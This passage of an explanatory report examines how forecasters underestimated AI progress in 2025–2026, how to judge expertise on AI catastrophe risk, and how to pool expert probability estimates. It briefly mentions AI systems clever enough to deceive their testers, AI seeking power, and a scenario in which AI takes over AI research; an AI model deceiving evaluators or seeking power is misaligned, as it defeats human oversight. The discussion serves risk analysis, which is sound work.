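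How well the 2016 respondents did also depended on when Alexander graded them. They gave a median date of 2066 for AI proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and in 2023 nobody could yet count that forecast against them.

### Mathematics in 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A computer has checked the proof, but the Clay Institute may take several years to recognise it. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The 2066 forecast was about forty years too late.

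Later forecasts were not much better. Todd reports that in the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, though they had to predict when AI would do it independently and a journal would publish the proof. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year.

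In August and September 2025, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. This is a base rate for human mathematicians, so it was a poor guide to what a new kind of solver would do. Others who gave low forecasts doubted that current AI could come up with new concepts. Many who gave high forecasts relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

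The rules for scoring this question may make the cautious experts look right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland notes that a solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognises it, at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no". Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Someone who foresaw the breakthrough but missed the rule and gave 90% for 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.81, while the median expert's 10% will score 0.01 (lower is better).

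Even the 2030 answer could be "no", because the Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognise the first solution and a similar delay would last until 2033. Some of the experts who gave low numbers for 2027 and 2030 cited the recognition rule, so their answers aren't evidence that they had a low opinion of AI's mathematical ability. The ESPAI date is better evidence that researchers underestimated AI.

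### Time horizons, test scores and revenue

Todd, who writes about AI and serves on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. That was more than most panellists expected, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 was also well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

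LEAP's forecasts of time horizons show one way such errors arise. In the panel's eighth wave, members forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

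The experts' and superforecasters' medians are almost exactly what the old trend would have given. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours reaches about 3.45 hours by the end of December. At the rate METR reported in November, doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches about 7.6 hours. Panel members may not have done this calculation, but Todd describes making a similar mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd's later forecast for this question was six hours, which still looked on track in October.

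Superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. If the length of task AI could manage at that reliability had doubled only every seven months after the May result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

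Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, whatever the leaders expected in six months took between six and eighteen. "Slightly" seems too mild, since some of their predictions would have taken three times as long as they expected.

Todd's list is strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities over these 18 months, but much weaker evidence about forecasters in general. Nearly all the questions concern test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, and one burst of fast progress could explain most of the errors. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people might now look too optimistic.

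### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's measurable predictions with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. At 75%, a development that the scenario places two years after publication would take two years and eight months.

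The overall figure averages results that varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the authors' model, but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure to 75% using the mean, or 84% using the median, but the authors considered this a worse measure.

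They deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to grade and for publishing an unflattering result. They did the grading themselves, so the exact percentage warrants some caution. The grades also cover only the early part of the scenario. No one can yet score the later part, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

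Not everyone underestimated AI's test scores. In a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025, 421 people forecast results for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
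| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Some people answered after a new OpenAI model had raised the starting scores on FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to about 72%.)

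The first two forecasts were nearly perfect and the next two were fairly close. But the respondents weren't typical experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their results show that people who take fast progress seriously can forecast test scores a year ahead, but not that researchers in general can.

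Within this group, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted test scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. Accurately predicting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that a person's longer-range dates are right. Two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how much the tests matter.

The same forecasters were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three of them, and the median forecasts had put the chances at 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score for these three is 0.26, about what the forecasters would have got by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much. Epoch AI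 points out that forecasters have less past data to work from when predicting effects outside the tests.

Political and cultural forecasts have often erred in the other direction, by predicting too much change. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast of the next five years by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents, and he was close on the scale of training. But he also expected a great surge in AI propaganda, much more effective AI persuasion and an internet divided into separate ideological camps. By his own account, the propaganda was less serious than he expected and the persuasion forecast was probably wrong. The internet did not divide in this way either. *AI 2027* predicted that China would combine its AI companies and computing power by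 mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

Most forecasters, like Todd, got one social question right by predicting that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Does forecasting skill carry over to long-run questions?

The XPT offers the most direct test of whether forecasters' track records can help readers decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, because the same people answered questions that could be scored and questions about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not share a distinctive view of these risks.

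This doesn't prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-run risks. Nobody knows the true risks, so the institute could only test whether accurate forecasters agreed about them. With 169 participants, it is also hard to distinguish a correlation smaller than about 0.15 from zero, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. The study could therefore have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one. Another set of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

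The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with that of superforecasters on short-range questions about topics such as share prices, conflicts and sport. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

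Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which makes them more accurate. The company also suspects that some systems mostly copy prediction markets, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair, because the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn.

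Metaculus's live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. They also avoid a flaw that *AI forecasting in 2026* finds in several earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters, which used questions whose answers were already known and might have leaked into the AI's research. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a forecaster's move from doubt to the view that AI is close to the best humans, though the writer works with an AI forecasting company. However ForecastBench should be read, AI is now very close to the best people on ordinary short-range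 questions.

Forecasters' skill on ordinary questions hasn't been enough to predict AI progress well. Alexander calls the field an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating its progress. One missed forecast at 5% is weak evidence, but it fits the other misses. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to disagree that AI is a special case. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. People who want to reduce a risk need answers to these questions. Language models' success in forecasting share prices and football is therefore a poor reason to trust their 10% estimate of existential risk, which Kauk reports.

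Nardo raises a related doubt about people with good records on AI. They earned those records mostly by extrapolating straight lines on charts, even when the results sounded absurd. Nardo argues that the future of AI will depend more and more on politics, such as whether the United States and China negotiate or how the public reacts to a serious accident, which nobody can predict from a chart. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from two scenarios with an author in common, but the AI Digest survey had a similar pattern. A forecaster's success with benchmarks should count for a lot in a forecast of next year's benchmarks, but for much less in one that depends on how governments behave.

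### What underestimating AI means for estimates of risk

Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, which is some reason to think they also underestimated its danger. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there are more years before 2100 in which it could do harm, and people have less time to prepare. Experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). If the results of 2026 persuaded them to raise that 20% to 60%, their estimate of the overall risk would rise to 6.8%.

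The estimate nearly doubles, which is a large change for a year's evidence. But it can't go above 10% unless they have reason to think that rapid progress is more dangerous than they had supposed. A high score in mathematics isn't such a reason, because it is weak evidence of whether AI systems will seek power, whether companies will use unsafe ones or whether governments will stop them.

The record also doesn't justify multiplying every low estimate by a standard factor. Some people predicted AI's abilities correctly but overestimated its effects on propaganda and public alarm. Most of the gap between the XPT's specialists and superforecasters remained when both assumed that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, so agreeing on dates wouldn't bring the two groups together.

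How far a sceptic should move depends on why their estimate was low. If they put the risk at 0.1% mainly because they thought AI wouldn't be able to do original research for decades, they have lost that reason and need a new estimate. If they chose 0.1% because they expected governments to step in after the first serious accidents, they have learned much less from the past two years. To test that view, they would need to see how governments respond to such accidents.

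## How to judge whether someone is an expert on the question

An estimate of extinction risk from AI depends on both how AI systems work and how governments respond to accidents. Someone who builds AI systems may know little about how governments respond. Whether that person is an expert depends on which question they are answering and whether their experience could have taught them the answer.

### When experience produces good judgment

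*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent.

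Nurses who care for seriously ill newborns can meet both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that the nurses were responding to real signs. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

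Practice can make people confident without making them accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid and was usually right, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands.

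In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) found that experienced astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly. Experts tend to do better when they judge things instead of people's behaviour, when those things stay the same, and when the task repeats and they find out whether they were right. Nurses, doctors and auditors were good at some of their tasks and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein think is true of most professions. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, reports that researchers, who once argued over whether experts have good judgment at all, now widely agree that it develops only under particular conditions.

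### Weather forecasters, doctors and forecasters of AI catastrophe

The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*), and its forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*) checked almost 13 million rain forecasts from three providers against records from 734 weather stations. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's average forecast for the next day was 20.1%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. Three days ahead, the average forecast was only 16.8%. Part of the shortfall may arise because the researchers counted missing forecasts as 0%, and the service usually left out forecasts of 10%.

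Even forecasters who get daily feedback have trouble calibrating very high and very low probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found that the channel's near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%. Most estimates of extinction risk from AI are below 30%.

Doctors see thousands of patients but get worse feedback than weather forecasters. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American doctors and other primary-care staff descriptions of common cases. For a patient with a fever and a cough, the median estimate of the chance of pneumonia was 80%, while the evidence supported 25–42%. After a clear chest X-ray, the median estimate was still 50%, while the evidence supported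 10–19%. Fully qualified doctors did no better than trainees. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same tendency to overestimate among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

One possible reason is that when a patient recovers after taking antibiotics, the doctor may never learn whether it was pneumonia. Nearly three-quarters of the American group would have prescribed antibiotics even after the clear X-ray. Better feedback seems to help. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed a series of chest X-rays. Those who learned whether they had been right were better at judging which of their later diagnoses to trust, though the experiment didn't establish why.

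People who forecast an AI catastrophe meet neither condition. The systems keep changing, the outcome depends on how companies and governments behave, and nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of this kind against the outcome. Replacing the experts with a statistical rule won't help either, because building one requires many similar cases with known outcomes. Such rules have done well in other fields. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which statistical rules beat professionals in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8.

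These conditions apply to intuition. An engineer who has never seen a bridge collapse can still calculate that one will, and others can check the calculation. Others can't check a scientist's gut feeling about extinction that way, and the scientist's confidence doesn't show whether the feeling is right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when the information is flimsy.

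### Which profession knows which part

The question of AI catastrophe has at least four parts, and different people know about each.

| Part of the question | Who knows most about it | Where their knowledge runs out |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems will be able to do | Researchers who train and test the newest systems | Abilities far beyond those of existing systems |
| Whether people can make them safe | Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, and computer-security specialists | Systems clever enough to deceive their testers |
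| How institutions will respond | Political scientists, economists, regulators and historians of technology | Events that move much faster than governments do |
| How badly it could end | Specialists in epidemics, nuclear war, and food and power supplies | A capable opponent that works against every attempt to recover |

Knowing one part of a question well doesn't make someone an expert on the whole question. Suppose a risk is the product of four probabilities, one for each step, with each conditional on the earlier steps having gone badly. An AI researcher knows that the first is 85%, but can say only that each of the others is between 10% and 60%. The product could then be anything from 0.085% to about 18%, so the researcher's expertise in the first step hardly narrows the answer.

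In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters disagreed mainly about AI's effects on the world, the area where AI researchers have the least special knowledge. Many also know little about the second part. Only 21% of the AI experts in Field's survey had heard of one of its central ideas.

Still, collecting a separate answer from each of four professions is not enough. A political scientist who imagines today's chatbots will give a poor answer about how governments would handle systems that outperform their advisers. Each specialist needs a concrete description of what the others expect and has to take it seriously.

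### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A layperson can't redo the experts' work but can look for signs of who knows more. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a layperson can check them without understanding the expert's methods. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such answers right must have relevant knowledge, and can then train other people or vouch for them. Nobody has such a track record on AI catastrophe, so there is no proven expert to train or vouch for others. Scored forecasts of AI's test results are some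 evidence of who understands the first part of the question, but much weaker evidence of who understands the rest.

Credentials are useful for judging expertise on the separate parts of the question. A doctorate in machine learning shows that established researchers were satisfied with someone's grasp of the field's methods. No university can award an equivalent qualification in forecasting human extinction, because there is no tested method to teach.

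When the outcome is decades away, the experts' arguments are the most useful evidence of their expertise. In many fields a layperson can't follow them, but much of the dispute about AI concerns matters that an educated reader can assess, such as whether companies would delay a profitable product. Where the argument becomes too technical, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. A quick, polished manner is much weaker evidence, since people can learn it.

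Goldman also distinguishes people who know the right answers in a field from those who know the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. No one can yet show that they are the first kind of expert on AI catastrophe. A layperson can identify the second kind by asking people to explain the best case against their own view.

### When more believers add nothing

Agreement from other experts is useful only if they might have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would have agreed whether the claim was true or false.

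The reasoning uses likelihood ratios. Suppose an expert would accept a certain claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Learning that the expert accepts it multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. When a second person agrees, the combined factor is

3 × P(second agrees if the claim is true) / P(second agrees if it is false)

where both probabilities assume that the first expert has already accepted it. For a blind follower both are 100%, so the factor stays at 3. It also stays at 3 for a lazy follower who agrees 80% of the time without checking, since 80% divided by 80% is 1. But if the second person looks for mistakes and agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% when it is false, the factor rises to 6. This person can have learned the whole argument from the first expert and still add evidence, provided they would probably have noticed if it was wrong.

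The formula for the effective number of experts shows that similar caution applies to numerical estimates. Goldman's version also explains why a small group can outweigh a large one. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a layperson would still have good reason to trust the biologists, because they depend less on a few leaders for their opinions.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle seems to have at least one kind of exception. If careful people chose to follow an expert after checking that expert's past work, an outsider can learn something about the expert's reliability from their choice, even if those people never checked the latest claim. Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it treats the expert's reliability as already known.

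In the AI debate, some people on each side have taken their views from a few well-known writers or scientists. A simple way to check for this is to ask someone what they think their favourite authority got wrong, because a person who has checked the arguments can usually name something.

### What each side stands to gain

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those with non-profit funding. The companies may have chosen to fund studies of better drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to check who funded a study.

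Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors believe AI will soon be very powerful and when customers believe it is safe. Even a warning can help them if it makes the product sound impressive or leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Safety researchers' funding and standing depend on people taking the danger seriously, and many chose the field because they were already worried. That doesn't make them wrong, just as choosing to study cancer because it seemed important doesn't make a doctor wrong about cancer. But their agreement with each other is weak evidence, for the same reason that the high estimates at the 2026 summit are.

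Critics have interests too. Someone known for exposing hype has an audience that expects more debunking, and would be embarrassed to say that a hyped claim was right. Researchers who study AI's present harms compete for money and attention with those who study extinction.

A layperson can use experts' interests to choose between them only when one side clearly has more at stake than the other. All three groups in this dispute have a lot at stake, so their interests are mainly a reason to check what they say.

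### Warnings against the speaker's own interest

A warning that could harm the speaker deserves more weight only if the prospect of harm mostly silences people with weak reasons. Suppose that if nothing were at stake, 60% of a company's researchers would issue a warning if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't, a ratio of 3. If speaking out would damage their careers, the figures might fall to 30% and 5%, which doubles the ratio to 6 and makes a warning stronger evidence. But they might also fall to 30% and 10%, which leaves the ratio at 3 and gives a warning no extra weight.

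In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his claim that researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Abandoning a career is a large sacrifice, so Coxon was probably sincere. How likely he was to be right depends on what he was in a position to know. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses and can at least find out whether each was at the scene. Coxon had firsthand experience to support his claim about how researchers at the two companies think. But nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, so he has only arguments about what one would do, like everyone else.

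The number of people who could have resigned also matters. If 5,000 people work at leading AI companies and, however safe the technology is, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting with a public warning in a given year, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of danger. A sharp rise in resignations would be stronger evidence, especially if those resigning had not been worried when they joined.

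Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The admission about the plan deserves more weight than the estimate, because it concerns his own job and reflects badly on his team and his employer. The estimate covers all four parts of the question, including several outside his field, and a high number makes his work seem more important. Even the admission may not be entirely against his interest, because Anthropic presents itself as honest about the danger.

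Statements that serve the speaker's interest can also be informative. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, reports that company leaders were forecasting artificial general intelligence within two to five years. It notes that these leaders want to raise money but also see the next systems before anyone else. Demis Hassabis's January 2025 remark about being close to solving a Millennium Problem was good publicity for Google DeepMind. Dismissing it as marketing would have meant ignoring useful information, since another company published an AI solution to one of these problems twenty months later.

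These cases suggest that a speaker's interests are a better guide to whether the speaker is sincere than to whether the claim is true, though there are too few cases to establish a rule.

### Six questions, and two people who disagree

1. Which part of the problem is the claim about, and has this person worked on it?
2. Have they had prompt feedback on similar judgments?
3. Do they answer the best argument against them?
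4. Did they check the claim, or would they have agreed with their allies anyway?
5. What do they gain if people believe them, and what did they believe before they had anything to gain?
6. What would change their mind, and has anything done so?

Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% in his six-step argument. Arvind Narayanan disagrees with him, and argued in an essay with Sayash Kapoor that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy.

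Carlsmith and Narayanan were both writing partly outside their fields. Carlsmith is a philosopher, and his argument includes judgments about engineering and politics. Narayanan is a computer scientist, but the essay is mostly about what makes a probability meaningful and what governments owe their citizens, which are philosophical questions. Neither has had feedback on forecasts of catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument is easier to check because he gives a number for each of its six steps, and a critic can challenge them one at a time. Narayanan's objection still applies to all six numbers, since Carlsmith had no set of similar cases to calculate them from. A reader can accept that objection and still think Carlsmith has described a plausible route to disaster.

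Neither Carlsmith nor Narayanan seems to be repeating someone else's view, since each set out a detailed argument of his own. Their interests don't give much reason to trust one over the other either. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, and Narayanan co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. Carlsmith has at least changed his estimate, though he raised it, the direction people around him would have welcomed. Narayanan's essay makes no forecast about AI that events could contradict, but a forecasting method that proved reliable on rare events would undermine its main argument.

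A reader who wants to go further could ask a specialist about one of Carlsmith's estimates, such as his 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet is a weak reason to raise that figure, because researchers often have no plan for a problem that later turns out to be manageable, and because an alignment researcher from outside the AI companies might judge the difficulty differently.

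## How to combine expert judgments into one estimate

Suppose five specialists put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Three common rules for combining (pooling) these estimates into one give answers between 4% and 15%.

The mean of the five forecasts is (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 50) / 5 = 15.2%, and the median is 5%. The third rule, which statisticians call the geometric mean of odds or logarithmic pooling, first converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), which is the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five forecasts become 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0421, which converts back to a probability of 0.0421 / 1.0421 = 4.0%.

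### What each rule assumes

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five specialists has the right probability but can't tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the mean of their forecasts. High forecasts dominate the mean. The specialist who said 50% contributes 10 of the 15.2 percentage points, and the three lowest forecasts together contribute 1.2.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains that the geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as a summary of evidence and averages that evidence. Moving a forecast from 1% to 0.1% takes about as much evidence as moving it from 9% to 50%, so both moves change the combined odds by about the same factor. The first move barely changes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

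The median uses only the order of the answers. It suits someone who suspects that the highest and lowest answers are careless, or who wants to know what a typical specialist thinks.

Changing one forecast at a time shows how differently the rules behave:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
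| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |

The last row shows a problem with the geometric mean of odds. Few people can say whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million, yet answering one in a million instead of one in a thousand divides the pooled answer by four. If one specialist answers 0%, the pooled answer is 0% whatever the others think.

Some theory supports the geometric rule. Someone who learns other people's opinions should ideally treat them as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that geometric pooling can give the same answer as this updating, which averaging probabilities can't do except in trivial cases. Their proof depends on assumptions about what the experts know, which nobody can check for a group of AI researchers. Simple averages have done well in practice. *Bayesian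 Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1993 judgment that they seem to work at least as well as more elaborate methods.

### Why the mean in AI risk surveys is three times the median

ESPAI's 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, nearly the same as for the five invented forecasts. The mean is higher than the median for the same reason. An answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5%, but up to 95 points above it.

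In the survey, the lower half of the answers were all 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The upper half contributed at least 13.7 points, so those answers averaged at least 27%. The mean therefore mostly reflects the views of the more worried half, rather than those of a typical researcher. It is still the correct figure to use if you think every respondent is equally likely to have the right probability, whereas the median would ignore how high the upper half's answers are.

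The geometric mean of odds cannot be used here because at least 5% of respondents answered 0%, and a single zero makes the mean zero. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number would largely determine the result.

### Extremising

Sometimes a pooled forecast should be more extreme than any forecast that went into it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. Two experts forecast tomorrow's flip. If they watched the same earlier flip and it landed heads, each should say 2/3, and so should anyone who combines their forecasts. If they watched different flips that both landed heads, each should still say 2/3, but someone who knows about both flips should say 3/4, which averaging the two forecasts can't produce.

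Extremising corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power, d, greater than 1. In the coin example, the pooled odds are 2 and the right odds are 3, so d should be about 1.6. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, when forecasters have different information, moving a pooled forecast slightly towards 0% or 100% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it.

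Extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast away from the middle, makes it less accurate when the experts share most of their evidence, because the same evidence is counted several times. It also reduces accuracy when the experts are overconfident, in which case the forecast should move towards the middle instead.

The starting point can matter even more. Raising odds to a power pushes a forecast away from 50%, which makes sense only if the experts would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. With d = 1.5, the pooled 4.0% from the five specialists falls to 0.9%. But suppose they would all have started from 1%. Their evidence has then moved them upwards, by a factor of about 4.2 in the odds, and extremising should push them further up:

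odds = 0.0101 × (0.0421 / 0.0101)^1.5 ≈ 0.086, or 7.9%

Extremising the same opinions with the same power gives 0.9% or 7.9%, depending on the starting point, and there is no agreed starting point for AI risk. AI researchers also share much of their evidence, and their errors are probably correlated, so it is better not to extremise their estimates.

### Cooke's classical model

Experts asked to estimate a quantity, such as how far the sea will rise, often answer with ranges. Averaging the ends of those ranges can be misleading. If one expert expects a rise of 0–20 cm and another expects 80–100 cm, the averaged range is 40–60 cm, which both experts think is wrong. Averaging the probabilities they give to each height keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging the ends of ranges produced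 results that failed a standard calibration test in 18 of 33 professional studies.

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke developed a way of weighting experts known as the classical model. The organisers mix the questions they care about with "seed questions" from the same field. They know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), which Cooke co-wrote, gives an example: how much ice, in kilograms per square metre, did Iceland's nine main ice caps gain or lose on average in 2009–10?

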